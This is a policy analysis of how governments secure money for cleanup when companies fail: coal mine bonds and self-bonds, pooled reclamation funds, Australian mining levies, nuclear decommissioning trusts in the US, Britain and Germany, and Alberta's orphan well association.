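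Metal mines can leave even larger cleanup bills, because some pollute water indefinitely and a fixed bond eventually runs out. Western Australia and Queensland now charge most mines a yearly levy instead of requiring a full bond. The levy raises money for abandoned sites, but one large default could cost far more than the mine paid in.

### How a coal bond works

Reclaiming a coal mine usually means filling in the pit, returning the land to roughly its original shape and replanting it. Landowners once had to bargain for this themselves, and the courts didn't always help them. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, an article in the California Law Review, recounts a case in which a coal company broke its promise to restore an Oklahoma couple's farm. A jury awarded them $5,000 for the clean-up, but the state's supreme court cut this to $300, the farm's loss in value from the damage.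 West Virginia had passed the first law requiring restoration in 1939. The law made strip miners post cash or a surety bond for every acre.

Congress extended the idea nationwide with the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977. A company must submit a reclamation plan and a guarantee before it can get a mining permit. According to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), the regulator, usually a state agency, sets the amount of the guarantee by estimating what the planned work would cost if someone else had to do it.

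The company gets the money back in stages. It can recover up to 60% of the bond after refilling and regrading the land, and more once plants are growing. It gets the rest only after the vegetation has survived for five years, or ten in dry areas. If the company defaults, the regulator claims the bond (called forfeiture) and uses the money to restore the land. A surety can instead restore the land itself if the regulator agrees.

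GAO counted more than 450 forfeited coal guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered reclamation in about 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, and regulators didn't yet know whether it would be enough in the rest. These figures leave out states with pooled funds, where bonds are deliberately set below cost. Coal guarantees still did far better than the old federal oil and gas bonds, probably because coal regulators set the amount for each site separately instead of accepting a flat minimum.

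Bonds priced site by site can still be too small. Kentucky's regulator left out the cost of moving equipment to and from the mine. In 2010 a federal review couldn't confirm that bonds were adequate in 10 of the 23 states it examined. Regulators can also discover a shortfall too late to collect it. In 2014 Utah asked a company to add $195,000 to its $445,000 bond, but the company had stopped mining in 2012 and gone bankrupt in 2013, so it never paid.

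### When companies guaranteed themselves

The 1977 act lets states accept self-bonds, whose value depends on the company's own finances. To qualify, a company must have a record of solvency and pass one of several tests, such as having an A credit rating or a net worth of at least $10 million. It can't self-bond for more than 25% of its US net worth.

GAO found these tests hard to apply. A company's accounts show its past finances, and a subsidiary could qualify even if its parent was in trouble. A state might also not know what the company had promised elsewhere. A company worth $1 billion could legally self-bond for $250 million, but three states that didn't share information might each accept a $200 million self-bond from it.

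Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest US coal producers, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Together they held about $2 billion in self-bonds. Alpha's share was about $676 million, including $262 million in West Virginia, according to Insurance Journal's *Alpha Natural Facing Big Insurance Buy for Abandoned Mines Shortfall* (2015).

Most of the rest was in Wyoming. In 2015 the state decided that Alpha no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace a $411 million self-bond, but Alpha went bankrupt first. Wyoming could have stopped the mining, but that would have cut off the income most likely to pay for restoration, so it let Alpha continue without a valid guarantee. In return, if Alpha had liquidated, the state would have received $61 million ahead of other creditors, about 15 cents per dollar of the self-bond. Wyoming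 made similar deals with Arch, for about $75 million against $486 million in self-bonds, and with Peabody, for about $127 million against $728 million.

Alpha replaced the Wyoming self-bond about 17 months after the state's order. It also reached a roughly $300 million settlement with West Virginia. Insurance Journal's *West Virginia, Alpha Natural Reach $300M Mine Cleanup Deal* (2016) lists $100 million in further bonds, $39 million in letters of credit or cash, $109 million of spending over ten years, and $50 million from the buyer of Alpha's Wyoming mines.

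By October 2017, all three companies had completed their reorganisation plans and had replaced, or were expected to replace, their self-bonds. The public therefore avoided a $2 billion bill, but only because the companies still had mines worth running.

GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress abolish self-bonding for coal. The federal government had already banned it for metal mines on public land in 2001, partly because companies financially sound enough to self-bond should have little trouble getting another guarantee. Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’* reported that a group representing Western landowners made the same point about the remaining coal self-bonds. This seems right to me as an objection to self-bonding in general.

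### One insurer for most of a state's mines

A surety bond should be safer than a self-bond because another company has promised to pay. By 2017 surety bonds made up $7.8 billion of the $10.2 billion in coal guarantees that regulators held. But many large insurers were leaving the coal business, and a small company near Nashville, Indemnity National, took much of their place.

By 2022, Indemnity had guaranteed at least $2 billion of coal clean-up, according to Insurance Journal's *The Tiny Insurance Company Standing Between Taxpayers and a Costly Coal Industry* (2022). It held more than 40% of Kentucky's coal bonds. In West Virginia it held 66.9%, or about $620 million, according to the West Virginia Legislative Auditor's *Special Reclamation Funds Report* (2021). Of the 27 coal companies there with at least $4 million in Indemnity bonds, 23 had been through bankruptcy or other financial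 trouble, or had bought their permits from bankrupt companies.

The auditor's figures show that Indemnity had little capital relative to the bonds it had issued. The US Treasury limits a single federal bond to 10% of a surety's capital and surplus, unless other insurers share the risk. Indemnity's limit was $7.25 million, which implies capital and surplus of about $73 million, less than an eighth of the value of its West Virginia coal bonds alone.

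In March 2020 one of Indemnity's clients, a coal company called ERP Environmental Fund, ran out of cash and laid off its entire staff. ERP had taken over many of its mines from the bankrupt Patriot Coal. Indemnity had issued almost all of ERP's roughly $115 million in bonds. West Virginia's mining regulator told a court that letting ERP go bankrupt could bankrupt Indemnity too. Instead of claiming all the bonds, the state asked for a receiver to run ERP.

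David Wiley, chief executive of Indemnity's parent company, said Indemnity would have survived because it had reserves, collateral from mine owners and reinsurance. He may be right, since the $73 million doesn't count collateral or reinsurance. But the regulator acted differently because it feared Indemnity would fail. Even so, the state let Indemnity's West Virginia bonds grow from about $450 million to $620 million over the following year.

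Wiley said that by late 2022 Indemnity had cut its exposure to ERP by 43%. Some of the reduction came from restoring land, but much came from transferring mines and their bonds to other companies. The main recipient was Blackhawk Mining, which had filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

When a surety fails, even its solvent clients lose their guarantees and have to find new ones at the same time. GAO's *The Availability of Reclamation Bonds for Surface Coal Mining* (1989) reports that six sureties became insolvent between 1985 and 1987, and that mine operators had to replace about 1,300 bonds worth $50 million. Regulators may also recover little from a failed surety. Alabama, for example, had collected only $127,000 of $760,000 by May 2017.

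The auditor recommended capping how much one surety could guarantee, which would spread the risk only if other sureties were willing to cover the remaining mines. West Virginia also passed a law to support a new mutual insurer for mining, citing the danger to the state's reclamation fund from troubled sureties. The new insurer would give companies an alternative to Indemnity, but because it would serve one industry in one state, it would be just as exposed to a fall in coal prices.

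### West Virginia's reclamation fund

West Virginia doesn't require most coal companies to guarantee the full cost of restoration. Since 2001 it has set bonds at $1,000 to $5,000 an acre, and a tax on every ton of coal pays into a pooled fund that covers the rest. The auditor compared the bonds with the cost of restoring sites that companies had forfeited up to August 2019:

| Type of permit | Restoration cost | Bonds | Share covered by bonds |
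|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Underground mines | $93.7 million | $4.4 million | 4.8% |
| Surface mines | $202.6 million | $23.4 million | 11.6% |
| Prospecting | $1.5 million | $0.1 million | 7.4% |
| Other sites, such as coal-washing plants | $61.0 million | $7.9 million | 13.0% |
| Total | $358.7 million | $35.9 million | 10.0% |

The state had collected only $27.2 million from the bonds, so the fund had to provide more than 90% of the money. Among 512 sites where the state had finished restoring the land, work had typically started more than five years after forfeiture.

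In March 2021 the fund held about $190 million. Its actuary expected existing permits to cost it $496.7 million over twenty years, which left about $307 million to raise, or $15 million a year. At the current tax of 27.9 cents a ton, raising that much would take about 55 million tons of coal a year. *West Virginia Coal* (Bostic, 2026), a presentation for the state's coal association, gives production of 87.8 million tons and tax revenue of $24.5 million. So the fund could still cover its expected costs after a fairly large fall in production, provided that defaults arrived gradually and newer permits didn't add too much to those costs.

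A later actuarial study reached a similar conclusion, projecting enough cash through 2043, according to the *2024 West Virginia Annual Evaluation Report* (2024) from OSMRE, the federal office that oversees coal mining. The latest balances from the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (2026) show that the main account held $16.0 million in September 2025 and a separate trust for water treatment held $207.9 million. The department can draw on the trust when the main account runs short.

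Several large defaults at once would be much harder to absorb. The auditor estimated that restoring ERP's remaining sites could cost $830 million, assuming that its $83 million in bonds would cover 10% of the cost, as bonds had historically. That estimate is probably too high. The actuary's projected costs per acre suggest that an average bond would cover about 45% of the cost at a surface mine and 17% at an underground one, which would put ERP's total between about $180 million and $480 million. The upper figure would still have emptied the fund, even if Indemnity had paid in full.

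The fund also depends on the industry whose failures it insures. If coal production falls, more companies are likely to default just as the tax brings in less. PolicyRisk's *West Virginia Builds a Database for Coal Mine Cleanup* reports that OSMRE declined to make the state publish a yearly finding on whether the fund is sufficient, so federal oversight may not give much warning of a shortfall.

### Idle mines and Blackjewel

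A bond pays only after a regulator declares a default, so a company can put off paying for clean-up by keeping its permit in force. Virginia Conservation Network's *Reclaiming Coal Mines* calls sites that produce no coal and undergo little restoration "zombie mines". In 2025 the group, which campaigns for faster clean-up, counted nearly 53,000 acres in need of restoration on Virginia's current surface mine permits.

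West Virginia lets a mine become inactive if the company shows that poor market conditions are temporary. The auditor found 61 permits that had passed the normal time limits, including 26 inactive for more than ten years and one inactive for 28. Many companies had to post a full-cost bond to get an extension, but only five of the 61 permits had one. The auditor estimated that the other 56 could cost the state's fund $279 million.

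Another 320 permits had the label "Active No Coal Removed", which neither state nor federal rules define. In 2020 the state moved 55 permits from inactive status to this category. The auditor questioned whether the label was a way to avoid full-cost bonds.

PolicyRisk's *OSM Greenlights More West Virginia Mining Bond Updates* reports that federal regulators have since approved inactive periods beyond the old three-year limit if the company shows a need. Since July 2026, piles of coal waste can stay inactive for more than ten years, but the company must post a bond for the full estimated cost, according to PolicyRisk's *West Virginia Tweaks Online Mining Permit Rules*. That is a reasonable compromise if the state enforces it, because the company can wait for a better market without leaving the public with the risk.

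Blackjewel and its affiliate Revelation Energy showed the risk of one owner accumulating old mines. They had taken over mines that larger companies no longer wanted, and filed for bankruptcy on 1 July 2019. Miners in Kentucky blocked a coal train to demand their unpaid wages.

Blackjewel's two large Wyoming mines fared better than many of its Appalachian ones. Their previous owner, Contura, had sold them in 2017, but the state had never transferred the permits, so Contura was still responsible for more than $200 million in bonds. Contura paid another company $90 million to take over the mines. In Appalachia, the court allowed Blackjewel in 2021 to abandon permits that it couldn't transfer, leaving regulators to pursue the sureties. Kentucky expected the bonds to fall at least $20 million short of the cost of reclamation.

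The Wyoming result was partly an accident of paperwork, but it supports holding a seller responsible until the buyer has its own permit and bond.

### Metal mines and permanent water treatment

Metal mines operate under different laws, and many of the oldest had no duty to restore the land. Boyd cites an estimate that the United States has 557,000 abandoned mines for metals and similar minerals, which would cost $32 billion to $72 billion to clean up.

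Summitville, a gold mine in southern Colorado, did have a bond. Its operator, which used cyanide to extract gold from crushed ore, went bankrupt in December 1992. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to take over immediately to stop contaminated water from overflowing. The state had required less than $10 million in financial assurance, but the clean-up has cost more than $150 million.

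Much of that cost comes from treating polluted water. When mining exposes certain rocks to air and rain, they produce acid that carries metals into streams, and this can continue for centuries. Colorado took over treatment at Summitville in 2021, at roughly $2 million a year. Paying for that indefinitely would take a fund of about $67 million if its investments earned 3% a year above inflation, or $100 million if they earned 2%. A bond that pays out once and is designed for work that ends is poorly suited to this.

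Coal mines can have the same problem. Regulators cannot approve a coal mine that they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the original bond includes nothing for treating it. If pollution appears anyway, the regulator has to ask for more money late in the mine's life, when the company may not have it. To fund treatment, Pennsylvania lets companies set up trusts, and West Virginia uses its coal tax. Three West Virginia trusts set up after the 2002 bankruptcy of Horizon Natural Resources held $11.5 million in June 2024. If a trust falls below its target, the state can ask the responsible company for more money, and it must return any surplus.

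The federal government could have required more from metal mines. The 1980 Superfund law, which governs the clean-up of hazardous sites, required EPA to set financial assurance rules for high-risk industries. EPA proposed a rule for metal mining in January 2017, after environmental groups went to court, but decided that December not to adopt it. EPA argued that modern mining practices and existing state and federal rules had reduced the risk. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2019. Mines must still meet the existing rules, but there is no separate Superfund guarantee if those rules prove inadequate.

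### Levies in Western Australia and Queensland

Western Australia used to require bonds from mining companies, but set them well below the full cost of restoration. In 2014 it moved most mines to a pooled fund instead. Each company reports how much land it has disturbed, the state estimates the restoration cost using a standard rate per hectare, and the company pays 1% of that estimate every year. A company with an estimated restoration cost of A$10 million therefore makes a non-refundable payment of A$100,000 a year.

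By 2023 the fund held roughly A$300 million, around 7% of the estimated restoration costs of about A$4 billion. That balance is enough if few mines fail. The levy would cover the fund's costs as long as mines representing no more than 1% of the total liability defaulted each year, assuming the fund recovered nothing from failed companies. The fund can also spend its interest on old mines whose owners disappeared before the levy began.

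The drawback soon became clear when the owner of the Ellendale diamond mine collapsed in 2015, after paying the levy for only about two years, and the liquidators disclaimed the site. Estimates put the clean-up cost at tens of millions of dollars, so other mining companies' levies might have to cover almost all of it. The fund also depends on accurate reports from the companies, and in 2022 the state's auditor general criticised how regulators monitored mines' compliance with environmental conditions.

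Queensland's scheme, which started in 2019, charges riskier companies more. An official assesses each company's finances and the project, and places it in one of four categories. The last column shows the payment for a site that would cost A$100 million to restore:

| Risk of default | What the company provides | Amount for a A$100 million site |
|---|---|---:|
| Very low | 0.5% a year to the pooled fund | A$500,000 a year |
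| Low | 1% a year to the pooled fund | A$1 million a year |
| Moderate | 2.75% a year to the pooled fund | A$2.75 million a year |
| High | A guarantee for the full cost | A$100 million |

The state can also exclude very large liabilities from the pool, because a default on one could empty it. This design addresses two weaknesses of West Virginia's fund, where financially weak companies pay the same tax per ton as strong ones and a few companies hold a large share of the permits. But a low-risk company that fails after five years will have contributed only 5% of its restoration cost. The scheme also began shortly before several years of high coal prices, so a long downturn would be a better test of it.

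Queensland's system depends heavily on the official noticing a company's decline early enough. A company that is moved from moderate to high risk suddenly has to find a full guarantee, just when sureties are least willing to provide one. Wyoming had the same problem when Alpha stopped qualifying for self-bonds, although Queensland would have collected some money beforehand.

A risk rating also has to measure whether a company will still have the money to restore its land, not just whether it knows how. West Virginia lets companies reduce their bonds by winning awards for good restoration work, and one award can lower the bonds on all of a company's sites indefinitely. Two companies with these discounts went on to forfeit 41 permits. At nine of the sites, the state collected less than $1 million in bonds but had spent $4.5 million by August 2019.

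## How have nuclear decommissioning funds performed?

US nuclear plant owners hold more than $95 billion in trust funds for dismantling their reactors. In the latest official review, every owner either had enough money or had guaranteed the shortfall. This is a much better record than for oil wells or mines. But the required amounts don't include the cost of storing spent fuel, and some companies that own closed plants have few other assets to draw on if the work costs more than expected.

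Britain's separate fund did much worse. It had collected too little when the company that owned the reactors needed a rescue in 2002, and taxpayers have since added billions. The most likely reason for the difference is that many US utilities could collect the money from customers who had no choice about paying, but too few reactor owners have failed for anyone to be sure.

### How the US trusts work

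Decommissioning a reactor means removing enough radioactive material for the regulator to end its licence. Since 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has required owners to secure money for this. Its rule 10 CFR 50.75 mainly covers the years when the reactor is running, and 10 CFR 50.82 covers the period after it closes.

The owner must secure at least a minimum sum, which the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* sets by formula. For a pressurised water reactor, the most common US type, with a heat output of P megawatts, the minimum in millions of 1986 dollars is

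75 + 0.0088P

This applies between 1,200 and 3,400 megawatts, and anything larger needs $105 million. The owner then multiplies the result by at least

0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B

where L, E and B show how many times the costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste have multiplied since 1986.

A 2,500-megawatt reactor therefore needs $97 million in 1986 dollars. If labour and energy now cost three times as much and waste burial costs fifteen times as much, the multiplier is 5.64 and the minimum is $547 million. More than half of the multiplier comes from waste burial, and a general inflation index would have missed the rise in burial costs. Owners must repeat this calculation every year, whereas the minimum bonds for federal oil wells stayed the same for more than sixty years.

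The money usually goes into a segregated trust fund. Before decommissioning starts, the trustee can't pay out anything except the fund's running costs without giving the NRC 30 working days to object. Owners that sell power at market prices also can't manage the fund's investments themselves, and their funds can't buy securities issued by companies that own reactors, because those securities might lose value just when the owner needed the money.

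An owner might fail before its trust is full, so the NRC lets owners rely on gradual payments alone only if they can recover the cost through regulated electricity prices or a charge that customers can't avoid. Other owners must pay everything in advance or guarantee the missing part, for example with a surety bond or a promise from a financially strong parent company. A surety that wants to withdraw must give at least 90 days' notice. If the owner can't find a replacement within 30 days, the surety must pay the full amount into the trust before its cover ends, and the NRC doesn't have to prove a default.

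The NRC added some of these conditions after utilities began selling reactors. At first it set terms for the trusts separately for each sale. In 1999 the commissioners told their staff to write standard terms, to make it more likely that the money would be available for decommissioning (NRC 2002).

Owners report on their funds every two years, or every year if the plant is within five years of closing or the company is involved in a merger. An owner that reports a shortfall must correct it by the next report.

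### After a reactor closes

The NRC releases the money in stages. According to eCFR's *Termination of license*, the owner can spend 3% of the formula amount on planning, which is about $16 million for the reactor above. It can spend another 20%, or $109 million, once the reactor has closed and the NRC has had its decommissioning plan for 90 days. To spend more, the owner must submit a cost estimate for that site.

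Withdrawals must pay for legitimate decommissioning work and leave enough in the trust to put the reactor into safe storage if something goes wrong. Every year, the owner compares the remaining money with the remaining cost and may assume growth of at most 2% a year above inflation. If $400 million is left and $500 million of work is due in five years, the owner can count on about $442 million and must guarantee the other $58 million.

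The owner normally has 60 years to finish decommissioning. Waiting lets radioactivity decay and gives the fund time to grow. At 2% a year above inflation, $600 million becomes about $1.6 billion in 50 years. But this works only if the fund earns those returns and a company still exists then to do the work.

The formula covers only the radioactive parts of the plant. It leaves out demolishing uncontaminated buildings and managing spent fuel, which the federal government is supposed to take away but hasn't. Owners of closed plants must report separately on their money for managing spent fuel. If that money falls short, they need only a plan to find more, but they must provide a guarantee for any shortfall in decommissioning money.

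### The latest funding review

*Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding* (Kock, 2026) reports the NRC's findings for the end of 2024. The trusts for the 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion, or roughly $890 million each, and none had a shortfall. The trusts for the 23 reactors in decommissioning held about $11.5 billion, and all 23 had enough money or had added other guarantees.

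These results don't show that every plant has enough to pay its final bill. Kock says the formula amount provides "the bulk of the funds" and is not the actual cost. The staff's judgement also relies on forecasts of investment returns and future costs. Markets had done well in the years before this review. But in 2009, after the financial crisis reduced the value of the trusts, the NRC asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up apparent shortfalls.

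A July 2026 NRC proposal would let owners of some new reactors guarantee funding based on a cost estimate for the reactor's design instead of the formula, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One*. The formula was written when reactors were large, so it may require more money than a small one needs. The NRC would have to approve each estimate, but nobody has dismantled many of these designs, and companies in other industries have often underestimated such costs. A separate September proposal would clarify how owners can use their trusts, according to Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

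### Plants that closed early

A decommissioning fund is more likely to fall short if its reactor closes early, because the fund misses years of contributions and investment growth and the money is needed sooner.

The NRC found that all 23 reactors in decommissioning had funding, which is encouraging because many of them closed before their licences expired. *Decommissioning Nuclear Power Plants*, by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, reports that ten reactors have finished decommissioning, though some still have spent fuel in storage.

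How an owner covered a shortfall in its fund depended on whether it still had customers to charge. Connecticut Yankee closed in 1996, about a decade early, and the estimated cost of decommissioning it rose sharply during the work. Federal regulators let the several utilities that owned the plant collect more from their customers long after it had stopped producing electricity.

Vermont Yankee, which closed in 2014, had no such customers because its owner, Entergy, sold power on the open market. The trust held about half of what Entergy expected to spend on decommissioning and storing the fuel, so Entergy planned to leave the reactor standing for decades while the money grew. The plant met the NRC's rules, but people living nearby faced a very long wait for it to be dismantled.

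### Selling a closed plant

Entergy instead sold Vermont Yankee in 2019 to NorthStar, a demolition company that promised to finish by 2030. Holtec, which makes storage containers for spent fuel, has bought Oyster Creek in New Jersey, Pilgrim in Massachusetts and Indian Point in New York. The buyer takes over the licence, the site and the trust fund. It profits mainly by doing the work for less than the fund contains.

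That gives the buyer a good reason to work quickly, and the land may be valuable afterwards. In July 2026 the NRC approved Holtec's plan for the last stage of work at Oyster Creek. The company wants to build new reactors there, according to Patel (2026) in *Holtec Targets 2036 for 1.36-GW SMR-300 Project at Oyster Creek*.

Critics worry that the trust could run out before the work is finished. The licence usually belongs to a subsidiary whose main asset is the trust itself, and the parent company owes only what it has agreed to guarantee. Suppose a subsidiary takes over a plant with $1 billion in its trust and expects to spend $900 million. If that estimate holds, the companies keep up to $100 million. If the work costs $1.2 billion and the parent has guaranteed $140 million, nobody is left to pay the last $60 million. Massachusetts made this kind of objection when Holtec applied to take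 over the Pilgrim plant, arguing that the state's taxpayers could have to pay.

Critics also object to how the buyers spend the trusts. A decommissioning company can hire its own affiliates, so a generous contract moves trust money to other companies in the same corporate group. Once decommissioning has begun, the owner no longer has to notify the NRC before each withdrawal, though the NRC can check the spending afterwards. It has cited Holtec for using trust money on local sponsorship and events, but only after the money was spent. The amounts were tiny compared with the trusts.

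Spent fuel is a bigger expense. The NRC has given several owners exemptions that let them use decommissioning money to store it. Owners can sue the federal government for failing to collect the fuel, but the NRC doesn't generally require them to use the damages to repay the trust. NRC staff once proposed letting all owners spend trust money this way without an exemption. The commissioners refused, according to a notice on the website of CILLRWCC, a group of states that cooperate on radioactive waste.

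Some states have negotiated stronger terms than the NRC requires. New York's 2021 agreement with Holtec keeps at least $400 million in Indian Point's trust for ten years and returns half of the fuel damages to the trust. States can negotiate such terms when the buyer needs their cooperation, but it would be simpler for the NRC to set them for every sale.

### Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund

Britain collected money from electricity customers before it had a decommissioning fund to hold the money. From 1990 to 1996, customers in England and Wales paid a levy that went mostly to the state-owned nuclear company. The company spent much of it on running costs and on building a new reactor, Sizewell B.

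The government privatised Sizewell B and seven older stations in 1996 as British Energy. It also set up what is now the Nuclear Liabilities Fund, with an initial £232 million, according to the National Audit Office's *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022). British Energy had to add regular payments, and the government hoped taxpayers would never have to contribute.

British Energy sold electricity in a competitive market. When prices fell, it ran short of cash, and in 2002 it asked the government for help. At the time, the fund held only about £0.4 billion. By 2005 the fund's estimated liabilities were £8.8 billion, partly because the rescue had also made it responsible for some spent fuel and waste.

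Under the rescue, the government agreed to pay whatever the fund couldn't. The fund also received the right to 64% of British Energy's spare cash, and could convert that right into shares. The right became more valuable as electricity prices recovered. The fund raised £2.3 billion by selling part of its stake in 2007, and another £4.4 billion when the French company EDF bought British Energy in 2009.

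EDF took over responsibility for decommissioning, but the government's guarantee remained. In 2022 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the sale had left taxpayers with "a disproportionate amount of risk", according to World Nuclear News' *UK parliament committee reviews AGR decommissioning funding*. By March 2021 the stations' operators had contributed £1.4 billion to the fund, while share sales and government payments had brought in £11.8 billion.

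The fund had £14.8 billion at that point, and the expected cost was £23.5 billion, nearly twice the 2005 estimate after inflation. Investment growth could cover some or all of the £8.7 billion difference, since some bills won't arrive for a century. But the fund had missed its target return in each of the previous seven years. It kept about 80% of its money in a government account, the National Loans Fund, which had mostly paid about 0.1% a year, while the target was above 5% for most of that time.

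In 2020 the fund's trustees wanted to move this money into better investments. That would have increased the official public debt figure, so the government instead gave the fund £5.1 billion on condition that the money stayed in the same account. A year later the trustees asked for £5.6 billion more, mainly because the government was raising the tax on the fund's profits, and the government again provided the money.

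Taxpayers were therefore guaranteeing a fund that had lent most of its money to the government. The fund's legal separation from EDF protected it from EDF's creditors, but did much less to protect taxpayers, who would have to repay the loan as well as cover any shortfall.

The guarantee also weakened EDF's incentive to save money. Until 2021 the fund reimbursed all of EDF's eligible costs, and officials had little power to reject a plan for being too expensive. EDF can now gain or lose up to £100 million depending on how well it removes the fuel and hands over the stations. Its performance could matter because looking after a closed station costs about £140 million a year until the fuel is removed and no more than £35 million a year afterwards. The National Audit Office estimated that the unexpected closure of one station, Dungeness B, could cost the fund an extra £0.5 billion to £1 billion.

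By March 2025 the fund had £20.7 billion, about £16 billion of it still in the government account, according to the Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025). The rest had grown by 6.9% a year over the previous decade. The fund plans to pay the earlier bills from the government account and let the other investments grow. Its 2025 review projects that those investments will cover all costs from the 2050s until the work ends in the 2120s, according to the Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Hunterston B becomes first UK AGR site to transfer to government for* (2026). At 6.9%, £4 billion would grow to about £21 billion in 25 years before inflation, but a slightly lower return would leave a large shortfall.

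In April 2026, Hunterston B, in Scotland, became the first of the seven older stations to return to state ownership. The government also appears to be giving up on saving for decommissioning in advance. The Public Accounts Committee's July *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at HM Treasury and the Permanent Secretary* (2026) concerns "the decision to no longer pre-fund decommissioning". If future governments pay the bills as they arrive, decommissioning will compete with hospitals and schools for money each year.

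New British reactors must have their own funding programmes, but this hasn't removed the public risk. In *Contingent Liabilities Notification*, Shanks (2025) reported to Parliament the new potential liabilities that the government took on when it agreed to support the Sizewell C power station.

### Germany's 2017 settlement

German utilities didn't have to put their decommissioning money in a separate fund. They recorded the future cost in their accounts and used the cash in their businesses, which amounted to self-bonding. The danger became obvious in 2014, when E.ON, one of the largest utilities, planned to move its reactors into a new company. The government prepared a law to keep parent companies liable, and E.ON decided to keep the reactors.

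In 2017 the reactor owners paid about €24 billion into a public fund, and in return the state took over storing and disposing of their radioactive waste. About €6 billion of the payment was a risk premium, roughly 35% on top of the expected cost. Because they paid this premium, the companies owe nothing more if storage and disposal exceed that cost.

The utilities are still responsible for closing and dismantling the reactors and packaging the waste, and they must pay whatever the work costs. The money for it is still on their balance sheets, so the public might have to pay if one of them failed.

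No one will know for decades whether the premium was large enough. Germany still has to choose a permanent site for its most dangerous waste. It aimed to do so by 2031, but officials now expect it to take until at least 2046. Taxpayers will pay if the delays and construction use up the premium and the fund's investment returns. Still, the government collected the money while the companies could afford it, and charged them for the risk it took on. Britain gave EDF similar protection without a comparable premium.

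### What explains the better US record?

The three countries differ in several ways at once:

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the money separate from the company? | Yes | Yes, from 1996 | No, until the 2017 payment for waste |
| Did much of it arrive early? | Yes, at most plants | No | Companies recorded the cost but kept the cash |
| Could owners charge customers who had no choice? | Many could, especially before the 1990s sales | Until 1996, but much of the money went elsewhere | Mostly until the market opened in 1998 |
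| Who pays if costs rise? | The owner and its guarantors | Taxpayers | Taxpayers for storage and disposal; utilities for the rest |

Keeping decommissioning money in a separate fund isn't enough by itself. British Energy's fund was separate, but it held £0.4 billion, too little to decommission eight power stations. Britain's earlier levy raised money from customers, but nobody put it in a separate fund. The US system collected money from customers and kept it in separate funds, which is probably the most important reason it succeeded.

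The effect of having regulated customers is harder to isolate. Many US reactors now belong to companies that sell power at market prices, and their trusts are in good condition too, but regulated customers had often paid in much of the money before those companies bought the plants. British Energy is a closer test because it had to fill its fund from competitive sales, and it got into trouble within six years. But it is only one company, and a badly timed fall in electricity prices might have caused it to fail even with a better fund.

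Early collection helped partly because many US reactors have run longer than planned. Most started with 40-year licences and later received 20-year extensions. A fund earning 2% a year above inflation that had only two-thirds of the necessary money in year 40 would have almost all of it by year 60, without new contributions. This benefit came partly from luck as well as good design, and owners of reactors that closed early didn't get it.

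Having few sites makes supervision much easier. NRC staff can read a funding report for each of 117 reactors, but no state could give the same attention to every old oil well, and nobody has a complete list of AI agents. The NRC must also approve a new owner before a licence changes hands, so a company can't quietly sell an old reactor to a buyer with no money. But Britain had even fewer stations, so the number of sites doesn't explain why its fund did worse.

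The NRC stations resident inspectors full-time at operating plants, which makes it almost impossible for an owner to disappear unnoticed. There is little evidence that the inspectors made the trusts any larger. Their job is mainly safety, and separate staff review the funds.

The US trusts also haven't faced the hardest test, which would be the bankruptcy of a decommissioning company with a half-dismantled reactor and an empty trust. FirstEnergy Solutions filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and the California utility PG&E in 2019, while they owned reactors. Both reorganised and kept their plants running, because the reactors still produced electricity worth selling. A half-dismantled reactor produces no electricity, so its owner would have nothing comparable to offer creditors.

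## Who does the work once the firm is gone?

Even with money to plug a failed firm's wells or stop its servers, someone must be responsible for doing it. The Canadian province of Alberta has a standing body that closes the wells of failed oil companies. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, has emergency operators under contract to take over failed domains. Australia had no one assigned to the job when the owner of an offshore oil vessel collapsed, and removing the vessel took about six years.

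Having an operator ready speeds up the takeover, but it doesn't guarantee that the job ends. ICANN's first emergency takeover took about a week, yet the domain was still on emergency servers seven years later. Alberta's backlog of wells is growing faster than the association can clear it.

| | Alberta's orphan wells | Australia's *Northern Endeavour* | Failed internet domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the failure? | The provincial energy regulator | Nobody had that job; the federal government stepped in | ICANN |
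| How fast is the takeover? | 13 months after receivership in the largest recent case | Upkeep began at liquidation; removal took about six years | About a week for the first domain, three months for the second |
| What does the new operator need? | A legal order and a list of sites | Ownership, contractors and insurance | A copy of the registration data, and ideally the old provider's help |
| Who pays? | Solvent oil companies, with public loans | The government first, then offshore oil and gas companies | The failed company's financial guarantee, if it is still valid |

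### Alberta's Orphan Well Association

The Orphan Well Association is a non-profit that plugs wells and restores land under powers delegated by the Alberta Energy Regulator. It was on the winning side in *Redwater*.

The regulator, not the Orphan Well Association, declares a well an orphan. According to the association's *Designating an Orphan*, the regulator may do so when a well has no financially viable or responsible owner. A well doesn't qualify while a receiver is managing it, because the receiver may still find a buyer.

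That search can take a while. Long Run Exploration, a gas producer, went into receivership in March 2025. The receiver gave up control of the company's remaining sites in April 2026, and the regulator immediately ordered the association to look after and close them, according to the Alberta Energy Regulator's *AER Designates Long Run Exploration Ltd.’s Sites to Orphan Well Association* (2026).

The association can step in earlier if a site is unsafe. The Orphan Well Association's *Sites at Risk* explains that the regulator first orders the company to take reasonable care of its wells. If the company doesn't, the association has to do it, and may shut down production or run the site for a while. It can also pay for insolvency proceedings, which a company with no cash may be unable to do.

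The regulator licenses every well, so the association starts with a list, but it must still check the list. The regulator handed over 4,031 Long Run wells. After checking them, the association counted 2,980 that needed plugging and 938 already sealed, The Narwhal reports.

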